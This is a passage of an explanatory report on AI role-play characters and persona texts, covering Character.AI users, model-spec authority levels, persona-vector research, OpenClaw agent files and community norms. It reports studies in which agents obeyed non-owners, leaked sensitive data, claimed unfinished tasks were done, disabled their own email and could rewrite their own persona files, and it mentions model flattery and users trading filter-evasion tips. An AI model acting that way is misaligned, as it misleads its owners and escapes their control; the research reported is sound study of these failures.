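| Trickster | Jokes, taboos and testing limits | A mafia boss |
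| Icon | Meeting or remixing someone famous | The rapper Eminem |
| Dark Soul | Sad or intense drama | A grumpy neighbour |
| Proxy | Acting out a real relationship | "Your annoying sister" |
| Mirror | Exploring a version of oneself | "Myself with glass super powers" |

The researchers describe three purposes for these characters: restoration (calming down or finding comfort), exploration (inventing things and testing limits), and transformation (working through an identity or a difficult experience). One character can serve all three. A teenager might complain to the grumpy neighbour after a bad day, write a tragedy about him, or try to cheer him up and learn something from the attempt. Many members also changed favourites as they changed shows, which is closer to following a fandom than to having one steady companion.

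Boyfriend and girlfriend characters hardly came up on the server, although they fill the list of popular characters. These teenagers may have wanted other things, but people are also less likely to mention a virtual boyfriend on a company's official server, under a username their friends know, than to chat with one in private. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that stigma may have hidden some uses. A study that relied only on what people say would have missed much of the romance, though popularity alone would not have shown that many young users complained about it.

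Users often complained that characters ignored their stated sexuality, called everyone "she", or turned a brother-and-sister story into a romance. Some teenagers found this especially distressing when they were playing a child. One wanted characters to admit that the user was cool and ask to be friends. Another wanted them to ask for consent before starting a romance.

The same community wanted looser filters on violence. Members objected when the site blocked a dragon attacking a village or warned them for punching someone, because the games and anime they liked contained worse. One complained that villains would suddenly develop morals and refuse to murder anybody. Some asked for detailed gore, which a parent might reasonably not want a 13-year-old to see.

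Many of these complaints make more sense as complaints about who directs the story, though they seem contradictory if we sort them by how much sex or violence people want. One teenager's fictional brother keeps flirting, and another's villain won't act evil. In both cases, the model doesn't portray the character as written. Its habits can persist even when a creator chooses the character's values. A 13-year-old objected that characters "don't act like how the description says".

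Some descriptions ask for things a child shouldn't have, so following them more faithfully wouldn't solve every problem. Blake and colleagues want moderation to consider why a user is engaging with dark material as well as what it contains. They admit they don't know how a system could reliably tell healthy experimentation from a real problem, especially when a teenager moves between the two in one conversation. Such a system would also have to guess motives from text, and people trying to get past it would learn which motives to claim.

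In March 2025, members organised a poll in which about 4,000 people voted on the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised. Almost 57 per cent chose 17, although many members were younger than that. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s that November, so the study describes a group that the site no longer officially serves.

### When people regret what they chose

Heavy use doesn't always mean users are getting what they want. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 Reddit posts about Character.AI "addiction", the users' own word for time on the site that felt out of their control. Several users posted screenshots showing up to 19 hours of use in a day. Others described losing sleep, neglecting friends and skipping classes. One user averaged almost seven hours a day hoping to cure their loneliness, but became lonelier.

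Most people who worried about their use thought it was bad for them, and they traded advice on cutting down, such as taking up a new hobby. A few disagreed. One was grateful that the site had drawn them away from other addictions that did real damage, and another saw it as an escape for people whose lives were too hard to bear.

These posts can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for the word "addict" and a misspelling of it, and drew on a small forum devoted to the subject, so they found people who already thought they had a problem. But the posts show why popularity is a poor measure of what people would want on reflection. A message from someone trying to quit raises a character's interaction count just as much as a message from a happy user. A platform that used those counts to decide which characters to promote could end up promoting the ones people were trying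 to quit.

### Who gets the blame

Users disagree about who is responsible when a character behaves badly. In the Reddit posts, some blamed the company and others blamed creators. One attributed "trash" experiences to creators who didn't know how to use the site. Others suspected the person chatting and asked what that person had done to make the character act that way. Several believed that characters pick up bad behavior from other people's conversations, and the companion users in Fan and colleagues' interviews held a similar belief.

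Some creators accepted responsibility and took characters offline to rewrite them. Others put a disclaimer in the greeting, warning that they didn't fully control what the character might say. The disclaimer is fair, as a small test by Kieserman and colleagues illustrates. They made 40 copies of one character and stated its age in only one field of each. When asked their age, 39 copies gave the right answer and one declined to answer. The model evidently receives every field. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions a copy contained, the more often it gave an age that appeared nowhere in the text.

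A creator who writes "gentle" in one field and "ruthless" in another can't know which trait the character will show. The company and the user also shape what the character says, so blaming the creator alone makes most sense when the creator asked for the bad behaviour in the description.

### How much model traffic is role-play

Character.AI is a single site with its own filters, so it helps to look also at demand on OpenRouter, where people can pick almost any model. JanitorAI's guide recommends OpenRouter for connecting outside models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic. From May to November 2025, the second half of the study period, role-play made up about 52 per cent of open-weight models' tokens, followed by programming at 15 to 20 per cent.

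Role-play's share of traffic varied by developer. It was about a third for Chinese open-weight models as a group, but role-play and casual chat together often exceeded two thirds of DeepSeek's traffic. Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of the traffic to Anthropic's Claude, and role-play made up very little.

Within the role-play category, nearly 60 per cent of tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6 per cent under resources for writers and 15.4 per cent under adult content. The last figure probably underestimates sexual role-play, because the classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In a role-play, those would usually come from the system prompt or the character card, so a chat that turned sexual later would still look like a game. On the other hand, the researchers counted everything with an adult label as role-play, whether or not anyone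 was playing a character.

The 52 per cent figure also has weaknesses. OpenRouter classified about 0.25 per cent of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. A hobbyist is probably more willing to accept that offer than a company with confidential code, which would inflate role-play's share. The figure measures tokens rather than users, and because every message includes the earlier chat, one devoted role-player can use as many tokens as many people asking single questions. This doesn't give role-play an advantage over programming, because programming prompts are usually much longer. The data also exclude people who run models at home.

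Open-weight models have also grown since then. They handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1 per cent in a 2026 snapshot that compares named open and closed models. If much of that growth came from programming, role-play's share of open-weight traffic will have fallen even if people role-play as much as before. Role-players are still active on OpenRouter, where JanitorAI and SillyTavern hold the first two places in the *Roleplay Rankings* for 2026.

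Role-players moved towards open-weight models during 2025. Closed models handled about 70 per cent of role-play tokens in May and 42 per cent by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to role-players because they are easier to customise and often have looser filters. This explanation would fit the complaints on Reddit and Discord.

Price could explain the switch just as well. Role-play was among the cheaper uses on OpenRouter, and the cost of a long chat rises quickly on an expensive model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Hy4 flash topped OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* in a recent week, and developers generally use "flash" for their faster, cheaper models. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether users switched models to save money or to escape a filter.

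## How far a persona text can change a model's values

A creator can write any values into a character card, but the model won't necessarily act on them. On Character.AI, for example, characters that users had written as villains developed morals and refused to murder anybody. How much a persona text can change depends on the model's training, what the company running it allows, and whether the model can act as well as talk.

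### Telling values from tone, task and knowledge

Most persona texts set a tone, a task and some facts as well as values. Value customisation, which changes the values a model acts on, is easiest to distinguish from changes to the other three when the character has to make a choice. Suppose a user offers Amos Pell, the lighthouse keeper, fifty pounds to borrow a rowing boat in the gale.

| New line in the card | What it changes | What Amos does |
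|---|---|---|
| "Gentle and well-spoken." | Tone | Refuses kindly |
| "Also rents boats to visitors." | Task | Quotes a price for tomorrow and refuses for tonight |
| "Knows the gale will blow out by ten." | Knowledge | Tells the user to wait until ten |
| "Believes adults may take their own risks." | Values | Gives a warning and hands over the oars |

The new fact about the weather changes what Amos does, but he is still applying his old rule about storms. Only the last line leads him to choose differently given the same facts.

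People disagree about where tone ends and values begin. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it removed most of what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the deleted passages included an instruction to love humanity, which he considers much more than style.

A character's values can differ from those the model applies to real people. A model can play a character who hands over the oars in a gale, since no real person is at risk, and still advise the user not to sail in one if asked outside the story. A persona text has a deeper effect if it also changes the advice the model gives about the user's own life, or what it does with the user's email when it works as an agent.

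### Who can overrule whom

A model can receive conflicting instructions from the company that made it, the business whose app it runs in and the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with this by giving every instruction one of five levels of authority. OpenAI calls the business the "developer", because it develops software that uses the model.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
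| Root | Nobody outside OpenAI, and no instruction in a chat | No detailed steps for making weapons; no hateful content about protected groups |
| System | Only OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore, except where the context makes it appropriate, as in art or science |
| Developer | The business | An app's instruction to discuss only gardening |
| User | The business or the user, by saying so | No gratuitous abuse, unless the user asks for a roast |
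| Guideline | The business or the user, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Mowshowitz compared this edition with the one of October 2026 and found the order fundamentally unchanged. The rule about controlling an action's side effects and telling the user about them moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change.

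The new edition also covers requests that a user may later regret, such as help with an angry email. The model can point out the likely regret and appeal to the user's considered values, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made.

Creators have no level of authority of their own in this system, so a card's authority depends on where the program puts it. If an app includes the card among its own instructions, the card has the business's authority. If a user types the same text into the chat, it has the user's authority. Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. A greeting normally enters the chat as one of the model's messages, so it can set a style for the model to continue but can't authorise anything.

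A hobbyist who connects SillyTavern to an OpenAI model through their own account counts as both the business and the user. This gives them more authority than they would have in ChatGPT, but they still can't change rules at the root or system level.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin. A character platform that runs its own model doesn't have to follow the Spec.

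### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. It mostly describes what Claude should weigh and why, in the hope that Claude can work out sensible rules for itself. Anthropic argues that fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, but accepts that they are more predictable and easier to test. It therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints" that no persona text can switch off, covering especially high-stakes behaviour such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

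A business that builds on Claude can change many other defaults. *Claude's New Constitution*, van Riel's summary for software engineers, lists tone, length, permitted subjects and the handling of explicit content on suitable platforms. Claude should treat the business roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. The business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude still shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Users can change somewhat less, though they can ask for swearing or harsh feedback.

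A card writer could look up a rule's level in OpenAI's Model Spec and see who may change it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is instead supposed to consider what the instruction is for, so the same cruel character might be fine in a novelist's app but unwelcome in a homework app.

Neither document treats the user as the final authority. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with openly acknowledging the uncomfortable point that its own interests generally take precedence over those of businesses and users. A hobbyist who customises Claude therefore chooses among values that Anthropic already allows.

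### Where adult content stands

Many card writers care most about permission for sexual role-play. In a 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI put its rule against erotica at system level, so neither businesses nor users could lift it. OpenAI also noted strong user support for a "grown-up mode" and said it was exploring one for age-appropriate settings.

OpenAI then decided to allow erotica for adults but repeatedly postponed the launch. By September 2026, the project had no release date and ChatGPT's existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

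The company has moved in the other direction for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version is also not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. That seems to rule out most boyfriend and girlfriend characters, however innocent. Elgan complains that OpenAI could evidently make the product less harmful for adults too but chose not to. Many adult card writers would object to that change because it would remove choices they want.

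### Why one line can shift the whole character

OpenAI says in the 2025 Spec that it trains its models on conversations in which they play one participant, the assistant. People use persona texts to ask a model to play someone else, or to play the assistant differently. Research on what happens inside models suggests why a short description can affect replies on subjects it doesn't mention.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied traits including malice, flattery and the invention of facts in two small open-weight models. For each trait, they wrote system prompts that encouraged it and others that discouraged it. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing text, as the models answered the same questions under both kinds of prompt. Subtracting the average activations under one kind of prompt from the average under the other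 gave a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call a persona vector.

When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the malice direction, its answers became more malicious without any instruction to be malicious. They also measured how far a system prompt had moved the model along a direction before it replied, and this predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. So a line such as "enjoys other people's misfortune" can probably move the model towards a general disposition that affects its replies on other subjects, outside the scene it was written for.

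*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared 275 characters in three larger open-weight models. In the models' activations, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Consultants and evaluators were close to it, and ghosts and hermits were far away. When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant, it took on other identities more readily.

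Models could also drift away from the assistant persona during a conversation. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature tended to cause this, while coding kept the model close to its usual character.

The training that produces the assistant limits how far a persona text can shift a model's values. When a villain suddenly becomes considerate, the model may be slipping back towards the character it learned to play most often. A persona text changes the model's activations for one conversation but not its parameters, so deleting the text removes its influence. Changing the parameters, as makers of uncensored models do, has a more lasting effect.

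Both studies used open-weight models because researchers need access to the activations. Their results may explain what card writers see in closed models, but those models have had different training and may resist some shifts more strongly. A direction for malice also doesn't fully describe a value. Someone can be kind in manner and still put profit before safety, and a measure of a few broad traits could miss that.

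### When the persona belongs to an agent

Values written into a persona text matter more when the model can take actions. Agents that run on OpenClaw can send emails, control a browser, manage a calendar and work with files. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found OpenClaw's persona and memory files in a hidden folder on the user's computer. The files are plain text, so an owner can rewrite an agent's character without programming.

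The two most important files divide the work between them. SOUL.md describes who the agent is, and AGENTS.md describes how it should operate. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, reproduce the default versions. The default SOUL.md begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It has four parts:

- Core Truths, such as having opinions and remembering that access to someone's life makes the agent a guest.
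- Boundaries, including keeping private things private and asking before acting externally when in doubt.
- Vibe, which covers tone.
- Continuity, which explains that the agent starts each session afresh and relies on its files for memory.

AGENTS.md is more practical. It lists which files to read at startup, what to write down and when to stay quiet in a group chat. It also contains values, written as rules. An agent may read files and search the web freely, but it should ask before sending an email or posting in public. It should never leak private data, and it should prefer moving a file to the bin over deleting it permanently. A person who edits only SOUL.md to make an agent bolder could therefore leave more cautious instructions in AGENTS.md.

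If someone turned Amos Pell into an OpenClaw agent, his line about storms might lead him to refuse to book a ferry on a windy day, or to cancel a ticket the user had already bought. That would be good acting in a story, but here it could affect a real journey. OpenAI's October 2026 edition has a root-level rule for a related problem. It says the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's main effects are just as real.

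The agent can also edit its own persona. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw gives the model its persona and operating files on every turn and lets the agent change them. The agent's values may therefore change without the owner choosing it. The default SOUL.md includes an instruction to tell the user about any edits to the file, but the agent may not follow it.

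Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and wide control over their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret but didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

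The agent that disabled its email was acting as if confidentiality mattered, but it lacked a sense of proportion and misjudged what its action would achieve. Adding the line "protect secrets" would not have fixed that, and a more forceful version might have made it worse. Because the researchers were looking for such failures, the study shows that they can happen but not how often.

Written principles seem to help somewhat. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding safety principles to its AGENTS.md file cut the share of harmful actions it carried out without checking from 26.7 to 13.3 per cent, though the share remained much higher when someone had tampered with the agent's files.

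### Thirteen agents on a social network

Wilson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the personality file, the model and the operating rules. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment. The program prompted each agent roughly every 20 minutes, for a total of about 400 sessions.

The control agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default files. Four agents had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model and four had different rules in AGENTS.md. The researchers counted words, question marks, the communities each agent took part in, and phrases that often signal disagreement, such as "I disagree" and "but".

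| Agent | What was different | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: cryptic, speaks rarely | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: warm and thorough | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
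| Mirror | Personality: adapts to others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: acts freely, keeps memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, keeps memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Drifter | Rules: acts freely, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
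| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The personality file affected message length the most. Explainer wrote 28 times as much per message as Oracle, while the wordiest of the other four models wrote a little over twice as much as the briefest. The agents with different operating rules wrote between 66 and 93 words per message.

The agents mostly followed the instructions in their personality files, which shows that such a file can control style for a week on a busy public site. Explainer's SOUL.md includes the principle that every idea deserves to be fully unpacked. Oracle's includes the principle that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, and it forbids questions. GPT 5.4 also asked no questions, but it had no such instruction, so two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

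The operating rules were less reliable. Ghost's file told it to prefer short responses and not to join new communities without careful consideration, but it wrote the longest messages in its group and visited more communities than any other agent in the study. Sentinel, which had the same rules but kept its memory, visited only four communities. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits about where to post. That may be right, but with only one agent of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

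The groups' regular prompts also differed, which complicates some comparisons. The control and personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the agents on other models only to engage with the platform, and the rules agents to follow AGENTS.md. This doesn't affect the comparison between the control and the personality agents, but it might help explain why the agents on all four other models disagreed more often than the control, and all four rules agents less often.

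The study also didn't measure values. Contrarian, whose file describes disagreement as a gift, used about three times as many disagreement phrases as the control. We don't know whether it would have been more willing than Mirror to reveal a secret or spend its owner's money. A test of values would have to give the agents such a choice, as with Amos and the boat, and keep everything else the same.

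### Asking for less flattery

Some customisation needs no jailbreak because it pushes a model towards what its developer already wants. Under the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI's models should not tell people what they want to hear, and a user who writes "don't praise work that doesn't deserve it" is asking for much the same thing.

Developers have struggled to do this by themselves. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. The problem has continued in some areas. Anthropic found flattery in 38 per cent of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted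 in May 2026.

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md is a widely shared prompt against flattery. Its instructions are to skip phrases such as "Great question!", to have opinions and not to be a "sycophant". Anyone who installs the program and leaves the file unchanged uses these instructions. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the control and the four agents on other models all had this file, but their rates of disagreement still ranged from 10.8 to 20.2 phrases per 100 sentences. The same request for frankness therefore probably has different effects on different models.

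More disagreement doesn't necessarily make an agent more honest, because an agent that always gives brutal feedback to a user who asks for it is still saying what the user asked to hear. Contrarian's file, for example, has an instruction to play devil's advocate even when it agrees with a position. Such an agent would criticise a good business plan as readily as a bad one, so the owner would learn very little from its criticism.

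A better test would give a model good and bad work, with and without the prompt, and check whether the prompt made its praise match the quality more closely. Just counting compliments would give a rude model a good score. The prompt's wording probably matters too. "Tell me what is wrong with this" implies that there is a fault to find, while "tell me whether this is ready to send" allows the model to say yes.

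The people who would benefit most from a prompt that reduces flattery may be the least likely to write one. A programmer who finds compliments tiresome will look up a way to stop them, but someone asking whether their partner is to blame for every argument may find agreement comforting and see nothing to correct. If developers want less flattery in those conversations, they can't rely on users to ask for it.

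## Which rules the communities set and what those rules let through

The people who write and share persona texts also set community norms, which are rules that members hold each other to, separate from a platform's terms or the law. For example, creators who tell another creator to take down a JanitorAI character are enforcing a norm, while JanitorAI staff who delete the character are applying the company's terms.

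Many of these communities meet on Reddit, where administrators enforce site-wide bans on harassment and threats, and volunteer moderators add rules for the forums they run. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of how chat groups write their rules, describes an earlier scheme for sorting Reddit's norms by how widely forums share them. The paper's examples are hate speech, which the whole site bans, spam, which many large forums ban, and links to Wikipedia, which a single forum might ban.

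Written rules are easy to find. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) collected them from more than 300,000 Reddit forums. Unwritten norms become visible only when someone breaks one and other members react. Communities have about six ways to enforce both kinds.

| Means | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | A volunteer deletes a post or bans its writer | Stops at the edge of the forum |
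| Exclusion | Members send someone elsewhere, or leave for a private group | Doesn't change anyone's mind |
| Ridicule | Members mock a post until its writer gives up | Hits unpopular ideas as hard as harmful ones |
| Correction | Members explain why a belief is wrong | Needs someone willing to listen |
| Tags and warnings | A creator labels a character so that others can avoid it | Also helps people who are looking for it |
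| Advice in guides | An experienced user tells newcomers how to behave | Nobody can check whether they do |

Reddit has begun to offer moderators an AI system that judges whether a post breaks the intent of a forum's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that the company tested it in over 700 communities and that moderators can have it flag posts or remove them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that volunteer moderators who stop applying their own rules will lose the knowledge that makes them good at it. For example, if a forum bans claims that chatbots are conscious and a member writes that her AI companion missed her today, a moderator who has read her posts for a year will know whether she means it literally.

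A rule can protect members, people outside the community, or the community's own survival. Communities can reasonably worry about survival, since Reddit has closed a jailbreak forum before. Members rarely say which of these they mean a rule to protect, and one rule can protect all three. A rough test is to ask who would be worse off if members broke the rule and no outsider ever noticed.

### What Graphika found in the character communities

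The fullest account of norms among character creators is *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online threats. Graphika's analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for three categories of character that were active on 31 January 2025: sexualised minors, characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, and hateful or violent extremists.

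To study the people behind the characters, the analysts took up to 20,000 posts from each of eight Reddit forums, choosing those that drew the most engagement between August 2024 and January 2025. The forums included those for Character.AI, JanitorAI, Chub AI and SillyTavern. Software grouped posts with similar meanings into five themes: customs, complaints and arguments about values; advice on building characters; general talk about AI; recommendations of less restricted platforms; and tips on getting past filters. The analysts also read archived posts from the anonymous message board 4chan and public Discord servers.

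Graphika found one point of broad agreement on Reddit, that people under 18 don't belong on platforms with adult content. It thinks the death of a teenage Character.AI user influenced this discussion, along with reports that the company tightened its moderation afterwards. That timing suggests that many adults were worried about losing their own freedom. In its heading for the finding, Graphika calls minors a "liability" for adult platforms, which describes them as a business risk. Still, the rule protects any child it keeps off an adult site, whatever the motive behind it. But it is hard to enforce because forum members can't check anyone's age, and their agreement doesn't show that any minors stayed away.

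Some Reddit members thought that sexualised characters who appear to be children went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. The way the two sites work may partly explain the difference. Reddit users have accounts with a history, and moderators can ban them. Most people on 4chan post without a name, so they have no reputation to lose. The 4chan group also ran regular contests for new characters, and some of the themes in 2024 led entrants to make sexualised minors. Attention from other members then rewarded the kind of character that some Reddit members objected to.

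Members were better at correcting each other's beliefs about the technology. A handful of Reddit users were troubled because a character had seemed sentient, and the replies generally explained that it wasn't. This norm plainly helps the upset member. The community also gives up nothing by following it, which may be why nobody argued about it.

These findings come from analysts' reading of the posts, and Graphika doesn't report how many people took each side. Choosing posts by engagement also favours those that drew the most reactions, and a post that moderators deleted within minutes would have had little chance to draw any.

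### How many harmful characters there were

| Category | Number found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised minors | 7,140 with one kind of label and about 4,000 with another | Chub AI |
| Sexualised minors | Over 100 | The other four platforms |
| Eating disorders and self-harm | No total | Mainly Character.AI |
| Hateful or violent extremists | No more than 50 on any platform | All five |

Graphika counted over 10,000 characters labelled as sexualised minors, nearly all of them on Chub AI, the card-sharing site. The analysts didn't chat with these characters, so the figure measures only what creators advertised. It may exaggerate the difference between the sites, because creators have good reason not to label such characters on platforms that remove them.

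The number of characters is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. Creators in Kieserman and colleagues' collection averaged 17 characters each, and at that rate about 600 people could have made 10,000. Nor does the number of characters show how much they are used. One scenario that Graphika placed in this category on JanitorAI had 4.5 million chats, while the Chub AI cards Graphika pictured had between 20,000 and 109,000 each. Chub AI's figures wouldn't include chats with a downloaded card.

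Disapproval on Reddit had little effect on any of this. A forum can ban a member for posting a card, but only Chub AI can remove the card from its own site, and it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

The communities are divided over whether a sexualised fictional child harms anyone outside the chat. Graphika argues, from its own earlier research, that such role-play can lead users to illegal material showing real children, but it doesn't test that claim here. Some of the characters depicted real people, including a well-known actress as a teenager, and those people have a stake in the matter whether or not Graphika is right. A norm based only on whether the user and the creator are content doesn't take them into account.

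Extremist characters were rare by comparison. They included real mass killers, historical extremists and racist stereotypes made for users to abuse. Most of the killers seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with their crimes as backstory, and some came from a fandom devoted to murderers, which predates chatbots. Characters that simply repeated an ideology appeared to be the work of individuals rather than communities. Community norms, low demand or the platforms' own moderation could each explain the low numbers. The analysts searched with a sample of keywords, so they will have missed some extremist characters.

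### When the norm itself does harm

The eating-disorder and self-harm characters came from networks that had existed on X and Tumblr long before language models became popular. Graphika found members teaching each other to make them, mostly on Character.AI. Some characters play a friend with the same illness who approves of whatever the user does. Others play a harsh coach who insults the user for eating. The ones Graphika pictured had between 3,000 and 15,000 chats. The analysts also easily got general-purpose chatbots to talk in similar ways, so deleting the characters in early 2025 would not have ended the practice.

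These communities have norms. Members encourage each other, share a vocabulary and argue about limits. Graphika notes that they were divided over whether to use contempt for fat people as motivation. But the main norm is to support each other in behaviour that can kill them. Many say they joined to feel less alone, and a companion character offers the same comfort at any hour. Nobody would be worse off if members broke this norm unnoticed, and a member who broke it by urging another to see a doctor would be helping them.

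The adults on Reddit who wanted children kept off adult sites and the people swapping anorexia-coach personas each acted on values their own group shared, so it isn't enough to ask whether a community governs itself.

### Why a forum for AI partners bans talk of consciousness

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, has the best-documented rules. Most of its members use ChatGPT rather than a character platform, and many keep a partner's personality consistent by writing *custom instructions*, ChatGPT's name for a user's standing system prompt. The forum had about 1,000 members in April 2025 and more than 75,000 by the time University of Toronto researchers described it in 2026.

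Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and set out its rules. Members must be adults, and their AI partners may not be depicted as minors. Members must also protect each other's privacy, put warnings on sensitive material, avoid politics and report trouble instead of confronting it. Posts must be at least 95 per cent human-written except in designated threads.

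The most unusual rule, Rule 8, bans discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious. According to the forum's description, quoted in The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), members voted for the rule, which covers posts by "you and your AI". Members report offending posts, and moderators delete them and ban the writers.

The moderators' public explanation for the rule is that such talk "tends to derail what the community is about", which concerns keeping the forum a pleasant place. A moderator named Chris gave Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, another reason, which had more to do with members' welfare. He recalled that some early members insisted their AI was conscious or even telepathic, and said the moderators wanted to stay with "observable reality". He believes that "ruining the magic" by learning how the technology works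 protects people's mental health. Another moderator, Ayrin, had suggested that nobody under 26 should have an AI companion, but Chris disagreed and preferred knowledge to an age limit.

If the rule is meant to protect people who might lose their grip on reality, it may work against that aim, because it separates them from people who disagree with them. The moderator of an AI-partner forum interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) described pointing believers to another community, where they could go "and leave us alone with all your delusional nonsense". This protects the members who stay, but those who leave will probably find more agreement and less correction.

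Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13 for *Large Language Lovers*. One interviewee described "two camps", those who think a companion only reflects what people put into it and those who suspect there is a little more to it. Another said that people who raise the second view on Reddit are often told they are mentally ill and should "go touch grass". Shapiro (2025) writes in *Mine Is Really Alive* that the group splintered twice, amid death threats and accusations of mental illness.

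Hostility on that scale doesn't seem typical. *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship* (2026) traced the paths that the forum's members take through other Reddit communities and found little toxicity along most of them, with spikes in a few forums about AI pornography or gender.

The character forums handled the same belief by explaining why it was mistaken. Someone frightened that a character might be alive is asking for reassurance, but someone happily convinced that their AI husband is alive would lose a great deal by accepting the correction. A moderator with thousands of posts to read may find a ban the only practical response, even if it doesn't help the believer.

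The rule also affects what outsiders can learn. Lee and colleagues asked three moderators from AI companion communities to approve their survey. Questions about how human a companion seemed raised concerns about implying consciousness, so the researchers removed those questions from the versions for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and one other forum. A low count of posts expressing belief in AI consciousness on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would largely reflect Rule 8 rather than members' beliefs. *Me and My Bot* (2026), another study of companion forums on Reddit, makes the general point that community norms shape what people write there.

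### What the partner forum's rules leave alone

The rules of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI deal much less with what happens between a member and a chatbot. None limits how long members spend with a partner or how much they depend on one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 9.5 per cent of posts acknowledged emotional dependence and 1.7 per cent mentioned suicidal thoughts. A quarter described a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3 per cent a net harm. These figures are rough because a language model classified the posts and agreed only moderately with a second model. They also come from popular posts on a forum whose rules require a supportive tone, so a post calling the relationship a mistake was less likely to enter the sample.

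Support can be very valuable to people who hide a relationship from their families, but it can also discourage members from telling someone that their companion is making them worse. The Justice, a student newspaper, calls the result an echo chamber. That seems a little strong, because members do discuss dependence and grief, though the ban on confrontation makes frank advice harder to give.

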